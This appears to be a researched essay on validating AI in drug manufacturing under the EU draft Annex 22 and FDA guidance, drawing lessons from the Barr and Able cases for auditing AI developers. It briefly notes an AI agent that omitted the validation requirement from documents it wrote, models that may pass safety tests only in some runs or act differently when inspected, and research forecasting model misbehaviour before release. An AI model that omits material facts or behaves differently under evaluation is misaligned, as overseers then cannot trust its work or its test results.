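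The measurement is worth doing even if the company never buys the camera, but chance can affect the comparison. Suppose inspectors find 360 out of 400 cracked tablets, or 90 percent, and the model finds 372 out of another 400, or 93 percent. If the two were equally good, chance alone would give the model a lead of three points or more about one time in 16. The model passes if the company only has to compare the two scores. It fails if the company has to prove with 95 percent confidence that the model is no worse, and a model exactly as good as the inspectors would fail that test 95 times in 100. The FDA's plans for medical devices avoid this problem by letting a company state in advance how large a loss in performance is acceptable, but the European draft has no such margin.

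In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) proposed wording that would accept "equivalent" performance. It also pointed out that AI may change a process too much for a direct comparison.

The company has to compare false rejections as well. According to IFPMA, conventional inspection software often rejects many good products, and image models can reduce that number. On a line that makes a million tablets a day, cutting wrongful rejections from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would save about 15,000 good tablets a day. A company could achieve the same saving by making the model more lenient, but the model could then pass more defective tablets, so the company has to set limits on both kinds of error before the test.

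### Keeping the test tablets away from the developers

The draft is strictest about test data. If the company takes its test images from a larger pool, it has to separate them before training starts, and nobody who has had access to them may develop or train the model. The company must keep the test images in one controlled place, without copies elsewhere, and log who opens or alters them. If a firm is too small to separate the staff who handle test data from those who train the model, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

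The same separation generally applies to physical objects. If staff photograph one cracked tablet ten times, then train the model on nine of the pictures and test it on the tenth, the model may recognise the tablet and score well without having learned to find cracks in general.

A company also has to record how many times it has used the test data. The draft sets no limit, although a poor version of the model can pass by chance in 20 attempts at the same test. The record at least lets an inspector ask why the model took 20 attempts to pass.

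ISPE accepts the principle of separate test data but finds the detailed instructions too hard to apply. In one comment it proposes deleting everything after the first sentence of this part, but in the next it keeps the access controls, the log and the ban on copies. The industry's experts therefore do not seem to have settled how much detail they want. The draft's detail is useful here because developers can easily break the principle accidentally.

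### Heat maps and undecided tablets

During testing, the system should record which features of an image led to each decision, and somebody has to review them before approving the results. For a camera, this could be a heat map showing which parts of the image had the most influence. If most of the cracked tablets in the training data came from a press with a darker belt, the model might learn to reject tablets on dark belts, and it would still score well on test tablets with the same pattern. A heat map would highlight the belt instead of the crack.

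The heat map shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output, but not how. If it highlights a shiny edge, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model responded to a chip or a reflection. IFPMA argues that manufacturers often need to understand only what an output means in its setting, not why the model produced it. For the tablet camera, a large test on varied tablets is stronger evidence than convincing heat maps, but the maps can reveal a flaw present in both the test images and the training data.

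The company should also record the model's confidence in each verdict and consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. In a factory that makes cheap tablets, the simplest policy is to throw the undecided ones away. If they made up half a percent of production, that would be 5,000 tablets a day. The company should still count them, because a sudden rise may be an early sign of drift that can be detected without inspecting any tablets. An "undecided" option gives little protection against a new kind of defect if the model accepts it with high confidence.

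Once the camera is running, change control covers the model, the equipment around it and the tablets. If the company alters the imprint on the tablet, it has to retest the model or fully justify not doing so. It also has to monitor for worse performance, which failing lights might cause, for example, and for images outside the range it described at the start.

### Less testing in return for human review

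A company can do less testing if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The draft then requires the company to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk and how much testing the model has had, people may have to review every output.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of how human review can fail. A client used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low. The developers had trained it on data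 from a sterile factory, but this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and gave low scores to deviations without them, including some that were high-risk.

The reviewers could not easily have seen this in any single case. The client found the error by looking at the results together. Human review of each output is therefore a poor substitute for testing when the likely errors form a pattern. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site not represented in the training data. Under the draft, the company should also have listed the sites in its description of the inputs.

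ISPE also objects to reviewing every output, but because of the cost. It would let software monitor the results and send unusual ones to an expert. That could have worked here if the software had compared sites, but software that looked only for unusual individual outputs would probably have missed the problem too.

Human review of every output is hardly possible for the tablet camera, since nobody can confirm a million results a day. This kind of review suits slower work, such as classifying deviations, if the company also tests its reviewers.

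### The case for excluding models that learn

The draft does not explain why it excludes adaptive models, but there is a strong argument for doing so. A test is evidence about the system the company tested. Suppose the camera passes a test with 9,276 defective tablets on Monday and then learns from that day's production. On Tuesday, an untested model decides which tablets reach patients, while the quality unit's file describes Monday's model, which no longer exists. Drapeau calls the validated state a claim about continuity, meaning that tomorrow's system is sufficiently connected to the one the company tested, and learning can break that connection on every shift.

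Small changes can still cause problems, even if, as a supporter of adaptive models could argue, most updates are usually small. Abbott's change of cap liner, for example, probably looked small too. Limiting the size of each update works for a control loop but not for the parameters of an image model, because a slight adjustment that improves the detection of chips may make specks harder to find.

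The company also cannot count on noticing the mistake afterwards. Somebody may find a wrongly rejected tablet in the reject bin, but a wrongly accepted one is sealed in a bottle. In its 2026 questions to experts, EMA singled out uses where deficiencies are hard to detect and the impact on patients is high. In such uses, the company may learn of a bad update only from patients.

A frozen model is also much easier to inspect. An inspector can check that the file in use is the one named in the test report. With an adaptive model, the inspector would have to judge the learning method, the data it has received since the last visit, and the limits on each update.

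Finally, the ban may restrict manufacturers little at present. IFPMA says that most current manufacturing applications use locked models, and a company can still retrain such a model and test the new version.

This argument is much weaker against models with random outputs. A frozen model that misses 1 percent of defects at random will miss about 1 percent tomorrow too, and a large enough test can establish that rate. Drapeau points out that drug companies already validate biological tests whose results naturally vary. Random output makes testing more expensive, because the company may have to repeat each input many times, and it prevents an exact replay of a doubtful decision. These problems are reasons to run more tests and keep better records, but they don't show that the test results stop being valid.

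### ISPE's case for graded control

ISPE asked the regulators to replace the exclusions with requirements that increase with risk. It objected that the draft divides all uses into critical and non-critical and never defines the "direct impact" that makes a use critical. It is unclear, for example, whether the tablet camera is still critical if inspectors check a sample of the accepted tablets afterwards. One company might decide that it isn't and use an adaptive model, while a more cautious one might apply the full rules to a minor tool.

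ISPE quotes ICH's guideline on risk management to support its claim that risk is not binary. The quoted sentence is about how formal a risk assessment should be, so it supports the claim less strongly than ISPE suggests. ISPE also cites ICH's three classes for a model's impact on quality, which are a better precedent.

ISPE's comments are thin on what an adaptive model in a high-risk use would have to prove. They ask for levels of control based on risk management, and mention "self-validating models" and measures such as the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If the camera gives a tablet a 90 percent chance of being cracked and it is cracked, the score for that tablet is 0.01. If the tablet is sound, the score is 0.81. Such a score helps to judge whether the model's confidence deserves trust, but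 it still describes only the version that produced the predictions. (The official form allowed 600 characters per comment, which left little room for a full method.)

Graded control works best when the grade depends on how much harm a bad update could do before something else stopped it. The software that recommends settings for the syringe machine could reasonably learn in use, because a separate inspection follows. The tablet camera has no such protection, so a graded system based on that risk would probably include the same rule as the draft, that people test each version before use.

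### Why the clauses do not fit a vendor's language model

Drapeau thinks people arguing over the ban have missed a more practical difficulty. Even if the regulators lifted the ban, a company that uses a language model on a vendor's servers would struggle to meet several other clauses of the draft.

| Requirement | Drapeau's objection |
|---|---|
| Test data kept out of training | The company cannot inspect the vast training data, so it cannot show that similar documents were not in it |
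| A record of the features behind each result | The model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer |
| A confidence score and an "undecided" result | The probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true |
| Change control | The vendor may alter the model or its instructions without the company noticing |

The objection about test data seems too strong. The draft lets a company collect its test data after training. If the vendor trained the model last year and the company tests it on investigations its staff wrote last month, those documents cannot have been in the training data. Very similar ones might have been, but that is less likely for a factory's confidential records. The company would need new test documents whenever the vendor retrained the model. It could also avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of a model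 whose developer publishes the parameters. Neither step would make the model's explanations or confidence more trustworthy.

Drapeau proposes to test the person and the model together. He compares this with an aseptic process simulation, in which operators fill containers with growth medium instead of a drug and carry out all their usual tasks. If bacteria grow, the whole arrangement has failed, even if the only fault was one operator's technique. Similarly, a company would qualify a particular reviewer to use a particular version of a system for a particular task. If any of these changed, the company would have to reassess the qualification.

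The task has to be narrow. Drapeau would require separate evidence for finding and summarising earlier deviations and for deciding what caused a new one. The company must first show that the model can do the task. It then tests whether the reviewer, under realistic time pressure, notices specific errors such as an invented reference or an altered fact.

This is a sensible way to measure human review, which companies often assume will work, but it takes a great deal of testing. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than 5 percent of errors, the company needs the reviewer to catch all 59 of 59 planted errors. With ten reviewers, three tasks and four versions a year, there would be 120 combinations, requiring 7,080 planted errors. The company could save work by retesting only what an update is likely to affect, if the vendor reveals enough about the update. People also tend to be more careful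 when they know they are being tested, so the company should hide some of the errors in ordinary work.

Drapeau concedes that reviewers may be unable to see some failures and may trust the model too readily. He also insists that the person who signs remains fully accountable, as an FDA warning letter of April 2026 (discussed in a later section) made clear. The proposal would not have prevented the mistake at Bhandari's client unless somebody had tested the tool and its reviewers on cases from the packaging site.

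### EMA reconsiders

The consultation received about 1,300 comments before it closed on 7 October 2025, according to EMA (2026). In February 2026, industry associations asked the agency to allow language models even in critical uses if companies had a robust way to manage the risk. The regulators replied that they had no position on the request yet.

By May, the drafting group was considering a major change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider a model's impact on quality and patients, and how a company could reduce the risks.

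EMA held an expert workshop on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group scheduled a closed session for the next day to review what it had heard. The event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the workshop's questions. Several concern guardrails, mechanisms that check or restrict what a model does. EMA asked how a company could prove that guardrails work, whether they would keep working after the model changed, and whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for AI under any safeguards.

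A guardrail could make the evidence easier to collect. Suppose a language model makes an error in 2 percent of its outputs and a guardrail catches 95 percent of those errors, so that one output in 1,000 contains an undetected error. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a company testing the model and guardrail together would need 2,995 outputs without an undetected error. Testing them separately would take 149 error-free outputs from the model and 59 known errors that the guardrail catches, but confidence in the combined result would fall to 90 percent. Separate testing works only if the known errors resemble those the model will really make. An update to the model may introduce new kinds of error, so the company would have to test the guardrail again even if the guardrail had not changed.

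EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations, including ISPE. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and asked the speakers to report disagreements among the experts. But most of the speakers belonged to organisations that wanted looser rules, and the drafting group should allow for that when weighing the evidence they presented.

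EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Drapeau reads the workshop as a sign that the ban may not survive, though he says this is his own interpretation. In February the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. According to Drapeau, the text is due to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026 under the inspectors' work plan.

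### The FDA rates the decision, not the type of model

The FDA has not proposed a similar ban. In 2023 its drug centre published a discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing, which, according to IFPMA, set out where the agency thought AI could help. In January 2025 the FDA issued a more detailed proposal, the draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it neither favours nor excludes any type of AI.

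The FDA proposes seven steps. A company states the question that the model will help answer, defines the model's exact role, and rates the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible in that role, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough.

The risk rating has two parts. "Decision consequence" is how much harm a wrong decision could do, and "model influence" is how much the decision depends on the model. The FDA's example is a camera that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence is high because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the company also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

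That rating is questionable. A sample will reveal a badly set pump that underfills every vial, but if only one vial in 100 is underfilled, a sample of 20 will usually contain none of them, and the decision about those vials depends almost entirely on the camera. A company should therefore rate the model's influence separately for each kind of fault. Otherwise the framework could give too much weight to tests of the finished product.

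No later step checks the tablet camera's results, so the FDA's method would probably rate it high-risk. The FDA would not forbid an adaptive version, but the company would have to convince the agency that its evidence still applied after the model changed. The agency also expects companies to maintain their models as the inputs drift. In practice, the FDA's approach and the draft European rules may therefore differ little for the riskiest uses and much more for uses with a good independent check.

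The guidance was still a draft when Drapeau wrote in August 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the FDA's AI plans uncertain.

In January 2026 the two agencies also issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which call for a risk-based approach throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). IFPMA notes that the principles do not specifically address manufacturing. The agencies are preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms as well. Neither the principles nor the glossary settles whether an adaptive model may be used for critical work.

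### What freezing buys and costs

Freezing a model keeps its test results relevant and the baseline for control charts stable, but it does not prevent drift, so a model that was excellent at approval may slowly get worse.

Whether this decay is worse than the risk of continued learning depends on how fast conditions change and how often an update goes wrong. Suppose the tablet camera misses 1 percent of defects when new and 0.2 percentage points more each month, until retraining returns the miss rate to 1 percent. An adaptive version learns every week and avoids this decay, but a bad update occasionally raises its miss rate to 20 percent. A monthly test detects the problem after about two weeks on average.

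| Model | Average miss rate | Worst miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, retrained every year | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Frozen, retrained every six months | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Adaptive, one update in 100 is bad | 1.4% | 20% |
| Adaptive, one update in 50 is bad | 1.8% | 20% |

In this example the adaptive model can be better on average, but its worst weeks are far worse than the frozen model's. The ranking also depends on whether one update in 50 or one in 100 goes wrong. That rate is very hard to establish, because showing that it is below one in 100 would take 299 good updates in a row, or nearly six years at one a week. A regulator who cares most about the worst batch has good reason to prefer the frozen camera.

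Faster change would reverse the result. If the miss rate rose by a whole point every week, a frozen model would miss more than 20 percent of defects after five months, and the company would have to retrain it far more often. At some point, the company would be unable to collect and label enough new defects for each test. For a camera, it would usually be better to find out why the images were changing so quickly and fix the cause.

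Some processes change quickly for reasons nobody can fix, such as natural variation in raw materials. EMA's guidance on process models describes a model that is updated every ten hours. The draft annex would exclude that model if the updates were automatic and its use were critical. A final text could resolve the conflict by allowing automatic updates where a quick and reliable measurement checks each new version before it affects the product. A laboratory sample could provide that check for a sensor, but checking the tablet camera would require another few thousand defective tablets.

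## Who signs, who inspects and what follows a failure

A rule requiring people to test each new version of a model before use has little force if a manager can skip the test to meet a deadline. Drug companies face the same temptation to skip tests whenever a batch is late. US law therefore gives one department, the quality unit, the authority to reject a batch, and inspectors and courts can act if the company ignores or weakens that department.

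### The quality unit's veto

The quality unit reviews each batch's record before the company releases the batch. The company must reject a batch that doesn't meet its specification, but it may reprocess the material and test it again.

The unit's staff work for the company they are checking, so managers can weaken the unit without abolishing it. They can give the final signature to someone who doesn't understand the evidence, or let staff know that they could lose their jobs for objecting. Both happened in cases described below.

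### Illegal without being defective

US law treats a drug made outside GMP as adulterated even if it passes every test, so a company breaks the law by shipping it across state lines. The government can act against the people responsible as well as the drug.

This lets the government avoid the sampling problem that made tests of intravenous fluids so unreliable. An inspector needs much less time to discover that a company never validated its autoclave than a laboratory needs to find a rare contaminated bottle.

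The rule also covers companies whose drugs have harmed nobody. To get an injunction, a court order to stop breaking the law, the government has to show that the company violated the rules and is likely to do so again, but not that anyone was hurt. A judge can still refuse the injunction, which gives some protection to a company with a minor lapse.

### From an inspection to a court order

FDA inspectors visit factories before the agency approves a drug, and at other times to check that the company follows GMP. They list their more serious findings on a form called a 483. The company can reply to these findings, which are not the agency's final decision. If the reply is inadequate, the FDA may send a warning letter, which the company typically has 15 working days to answer. After that, the agency can withhold approval of new products, seize drugs or ask for an injunction. If a factory refuses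 an inspection, its drugs count as adulterated (McDowall, 2025, *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*).

For a foreign factory, the FDA can issue an import alert, which lets officials stop products at the border. It issued one in 2008 against the Indian company Ranbaxy for repeated GMP violations (Gaffney's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*, 2013). Ranbaxy had also given the FDA false dates for shelf-life tests, some of which it ran on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*). In 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

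The case that did most to define the rules on testing involved Barr Laboratories, which made generic drugs at Northvale in New Jersey and Pomona in New York. During an ordinary inspection at Northvale in 1989, inspectors made six general observations, including that Barr had not validated its processes and did not explain its retests. They returned in 1991 and criticised 19 products at Pomona alone. In February 1992 they listed 75 criticisms at Northvale and 47 at Pomona, many of them repeats.

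Barr sued the FDA that April over rules it considered ad hoc, and the government sued Barr in June. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, heard more than 2,300 pages of testimony and compared the two sides to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner". His 1993 opinion in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* criticised both sides.

By then, more than three years after the first inspection, Barr had suspended 115 products and was still making 60. The court stopped it from distributing 24 of these until it had validated them. It allowed Barr to keep selling another 15 during validation, under stricter testing, and ordered recalls of individual batches. It let the company stay open because Barr had improved a great deal, although the judge suspected that the lawsuit had prompted the improvement. He also had little confidence in Barr's choice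 of an employee without scientific training to sign off investigations of failed tests.

### What to do with a failing result

FDA's witnesses argued that a batch with a single failing result had to be rejected unless the company could invalidate that result. Barr did not count a result as a failure until further tests had confirmed it. The court called the government's approach extreme, but also found that Barr had been far too willing to test again and ignore the first result.

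A failing result can come from a mistake in the laboratory, an operator's mistake in the factory, or a fault in the process. Only the last two mean that the batch has failed. The analyst and a supervisor therefore have to check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and record what they find. If they find a laboratory error, they can discard the result and repeat the test. If they find a manufacturing error, passing retests can't make the batch acceptable, because "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality".

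Investigators often find no cause for a failed test. The company may then retest the same sample, but it must decide beforehand when to stop. Barr had two more analysts repeat the test, and released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results passed. The court rejected this rule and left the number of retests to scientific judgement. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four or five out of six were not enough, but that seven out of eight might be.

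Suppose a bad batch has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test, and the results are independent. If the company keeps testing until the batch passes, it has a 97 percent chance of success within ten tries (1 − 0.7^10). The table shows what happens after a first failure if the company instead requires a fixed number of passes in a row.

| Passes required after the first failure | Bad batch gets through | Good batch gets through |
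|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 98% |
| 2 | 9% | 96% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 87% |

The last column assumes that a good batch passes each test 98 percent of the time. Seven retests would therefore reject some good batches, but they would stop nearly all the bad ones.

The court also restricted averaging and resampling, which can both hide a failing result. Strengths of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which meets a lower limit of 90 even though two of the three results are below it. A company also can't normally take a new sample from the batch unless it has evidence that the first was unrepresentative. Barr had tested ten tablets of aspirin with codeine and found one with only 64.8 percent of the intended codeine. It tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. The court ordered a recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and nobody had a reason to doubt the first ten.

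AI developers could apply the same rules to failed safety tests. If a grading script marks refusals as harmful answers, that counts as a laboratory error, and the developer can correct the script and rerun the test. But if a model gives harmful answers in one run out of three and nobody finds a fault in the test, the developer can't use the two clean runs to dismiss the failed one.

### How many batches the court wanted

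Barr tried to validate many of its existing products from the records of past batches. For a new product, the court accepted the customary minimum of three consecutive batches, made under close control and tested intensively. Past batches are weaker evidence because the company tested each one less and can't retest it, so the court wanted more of them.

The government's expert asked for at least ten batches. Barr argued that a statistical analysis needed very few, though its own statistician was unwilling to rely on five. The court ruled that five were too few and that companies should generally aim for 20 to 30. It refused to set an exact minimum because one would have been arbitrary, might have encouraged careful companies to do less, and would have ruled out validating rarely made products from their records.

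It also considered a batch failure rate of 10 percent unacceptable. The judge gave no calculation connecting the two figures, but they are consistent. By the earlier formula, 30 batches without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate, while ten give 26 percent.

A company has to include every batch from the chosen period or explain why it left one out. Barr's control charts did not satisfy the court either, because they plotted only the average result for each batch and nobody had reviewed the underlying data. The statistician who made them conceded that "statistics in itself is absolutely not a validation process".

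Barr also pointed out that the FDA had approved its procedures. The court replied that approval is often based on a smaller batch, and that a company must correct any process that later proves faulty. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from defending a failing model by arguing that each update followed an approved plan.

### Able's false records

Inspectors at Barr could see many of the failing results in its files, but at Able Laboratories, another generic manufacturer in New Jersey, staff replaced failing results with passing ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charge against one manager, *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, alleges that the conspiracy ran from about 1999 to May 2005.

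When inspectors finally examined the electronic data, they found dozens of altered results (FDA, 2005). In one dissolution test, a tablet from a validation batch of atenolol, a heart drug, released 30.9 percent of its drug. The required minimum was 85 percent, and Able reported 102.8 percent. Analysts and supervisors had changed sample weights, substituted vials, and cut and pasted the printed traces from the instruments.

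Able also used false data to avoid a test. In March 2004 it asked the FDA to let it stop checking whether the powder for a painkiller was evenly mixed, and it left failing results out of the application. One sample had contained 238.5 percent of the intended amount of the drug. The FDA agreed to the change that September. Any scheme that reduces oversight in return for good results, including a change plan for an AI model, is open to the same abuse.

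Able had passed several inspections before this came out. McDowall explains that the inspectors had concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate, and that a whistleblower prompted the inspection of May 2005. The laboratory's software kept an audit trail that nobody could switch off, so the inspectors could trace the changes. Able's quality unit could have traced them too, but it did not review the trail, and the FDA found that the unit lacked the authority to investigate errors fully. In McDowall's account, senior managers expected every batch to pass and staff feared for their jobs.

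Able recalled all 3,184 batches and was bankrupt by October. Six people from its quality-control department pleaded guilty, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). They described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company". The vice president responsible for quality went to prison for 18 months, and the FDA later banned several of those involved from working for drug companies for five years. The agency also added an audit of the underlying data to its pre-approval inspections.

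An auditor who reads only an AI developer's final report is in the same position as Able's early inspectors, because the report can look the same whether the system passed on its first run or its fifth. The auditor needs the original logs of every run, stored where the people who ran the tests can't delete them. McDowall thinks that laboratories have learned very little from Able and that dishonest companies have merely become subtler. Some now abort a run after seeing the first results, which would be just as easy with an AI test.

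### The AI agent that never mentioned validation

In October 2025 FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. They found insects and filth, and learned that the firm released products without testing them for microbes. The firm also told the inspectors it used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

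A separate section of FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, cites the company for failing to review what AI had written. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications, whoever or whatever drafts them. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output the company uses for GMP work.

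The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without validating the process. The firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. This omission would have been hard to find by proofreading the agent's documents, since a reviewer would have had to know the rules well enough to notice that something was missing.

The FDA's warning letter to Purolea was the fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The letter leaves little doubt about who is responsible, but Purolea is an easy case. If specialists at a large company signed 200 AI-written procedures a week, an inspector would have to find out whether anyone had read them before signing.

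### Whether validation has made drugs better

Nobody appears to have tested this with a controlled comparison. The FDA applied its 1978 rules to the whole US industry, so no similar group of factories operated without them.

Recall figures are hard to interpret because they depend on what inspectors find. Able Labs alone accounted for half of the substantial rise in recalled products in 2005, according to Pink Sheet's *Able Labs Recall Of All Marketed Products Boosts 2005 Drug Recall Total*. Its drugs had problems before that year, but the earlier, lower totals did not reflect them.

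The FDA studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and linked 62 percent of the disruptions to manufacturing or quality problems, Pharmaceutical Executive reports. Higher demand accounted for 12 percent, natural disasters for 5 percent and discontinued products for 3 percent. The causes of the remaining 18 percent were unknown (FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality*).

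So quality problems remained common decades after validation became compulsory. But the figure covers only drugs that ran short, and it doesn't show how many problems validation prevented. Even if validation had prevented 900 of 1,000 quality-related shortages, quality could still be the main cause of the remaining shortages.

Enforcement can also cause a shortage when a factory stops production to correct violations. In 1971 the government hesitated to recall Abbott's fluids because it feared a shortage. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASHP* cites a 2021 study by the purchasing company Vizient, which found that factories with many violations were more likely to have shortages. Poor quality, the response to the violations, or both might explain this.

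FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) attributes much of the shortage problem to the market. GMP sets a minimum standard, and buyers have little information about which factories exceed it, so they choose mainly on price. The drugs in the study had been approved a median of almost 35 years earlier, and their median price before the shortage was $8.73 per unit. A manufacturer that spent more on reliable production would have had trouble earning the money back.

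The case for validation is strongest where engineers can explain how it prevents harm, as with heating bottles in an autoclave, and much weaker for the paperwork added over time. AI auditors could collect better evidence from the start. There are too few large developers to compare audited companies with unaudited ones, but auditors could repeat a random sample of past evaluations and publish how often their results differ from the company's.

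### Who can stop an AI release

The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September and that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

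The EU's AI Act is binding and requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. For most of the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

| Power | Drugs in the United States | White House commitments | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
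|---|---|---|---|
| Block a release from inside | The quality unit, by law | The safety team, if the company gives it that authority | The company must have a quality system, but no independent unit with a veto |
| Check before sale | The FDA, for most new drugs | An auditor the company hires | Usually the company itself |
| Enter the site | FDA inspectors | The auditor, as far as the company agrees | National authorities |
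| Remove a product from sale | A court, at the government's request | Nobody | National authorities |
| Punish false records | Prison, fines and bans from the industry | No penalty of their own | Fines on the company for misleading the authorities |

The US commitments therefore lack nearly all of the FDA's legal powers. General fraud law and some state laws may still apply to a developer that lies about its tests, but no federal rule makes a model illegal because its developer tested it badly. A safety team is no stronger than Able's quality unit if the chief executive can overrule its objection a week before launch, and an auditor is similarly weak if the company can replace it. The commitments could be useful if the contracts guaranteed access to original logs and let the auditor report serious problems to the government.

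The European authorities have many more of the FDA's powers, including the power to demand documents and order a system off the market. The Act mostly lacks an outside check before sale, and it sets no prison terms for people who falsify records. Its rules for high-risk systems have no enforcement record comparable to the FDA's.

The speed of enforcement matters more for AI than for drugs. Barr sold much the same tablets throughout the years between its first bad inspection and the court's order, so the order still applied to products that patients were taking. An AI developer could replace its model several times in that period. A penalty might still deter the next violation by then, but only someone with the authority to hold the release could have kept the original model out of use.

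## Assumptions that general-purpose AI does not meet

Someone with the authority to hold a release still needs evidence for the decision. A drug company's quality unit can usually get it because of certain properties of medicines and their production. The company can list what to measure and knows what the product is for. It understands the main causes of variation and decides when anything changes. A batch of tablets also can't behave differently when inspected. The vial inspection model has most of these properties too. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has few of them, and an agent built on such a model may have fewer still.

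### A finite list of attributes and one intended use

A tablet's specification might contain a dozen tests, but nobody can write such a short list for a model that people ask for tax advice, computer code and comfort after a bereavement. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-team tests with the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

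Even known harms require a lot of testing. Suppose a certifier wants to check ten attributes of an assistant, such as accuracy and protection of private data, for 20 tasks in five languages, which makes 1,000 combinations. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 takes 299 tests without a failure for each combination, or 299,000 tests in total. An assistant that fails only once in 1,000 tries would still miss this standard by chance in about 260 of the combinations. If the assistant is an agent that can use email, browse the web and make payments, the certifier also has to test what it does with these tools in different orders.

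Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since doctors may prescribe a medicine for uses the regulator never assessed. A tablet contains the same dose whatever the patient takes it for, but a model's accuracy depends heavily on the question.

The best solution is to certify one use of a general-purpose model instead of the whole model. A drug company could approve an assistant only for summarising past deviations at one factory, and block other requests. The assistant would then have an intended use and a manageable list of attributes, although the company would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

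A regulator could also give up on a complete list and test only for the worst harms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposes mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. His list is short enough to use, but a model could pass all four tests and still give patients dangerous medical advice. Such tests can help a government decide whether a release threatens the public, but they can't establish that the model is fit for any particular job.

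### A maker who understands the process

Under the FDA's 2004 guidance on PAT, a process counts as "well understood" only if the company can explain the critical sources of variation, manage them and predict quality reliably.

Every copy of a frozen model is identical, so AI developers have the advantage of no variation between batches. Variation comes instead from what users type, randomness in the answers, and the training of each new version. Developers know many of these sources, but the FDA also wants an explanation of their effects. A tablet maker can explain why damp powder makes weak tablets, but it is much harder for an AI developer to explain why a change of wording makes a model give a harmful answer.

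Researchers in interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for aiming at full understanding. Yet it concedes that one promising approach, training models with few internal connections so that people can trace them, can't scale to the most advanced models. The hope is that researchers will learn how to study larger models by first understanding small ones thoroughly. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that this will work, because a model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Even on the optimistic view, a full explanation of a leading model is still some way off.

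Attempts to predict misbehaviour before release have gone better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way for OpenAI to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these counts with the misbehaviour seen after release.

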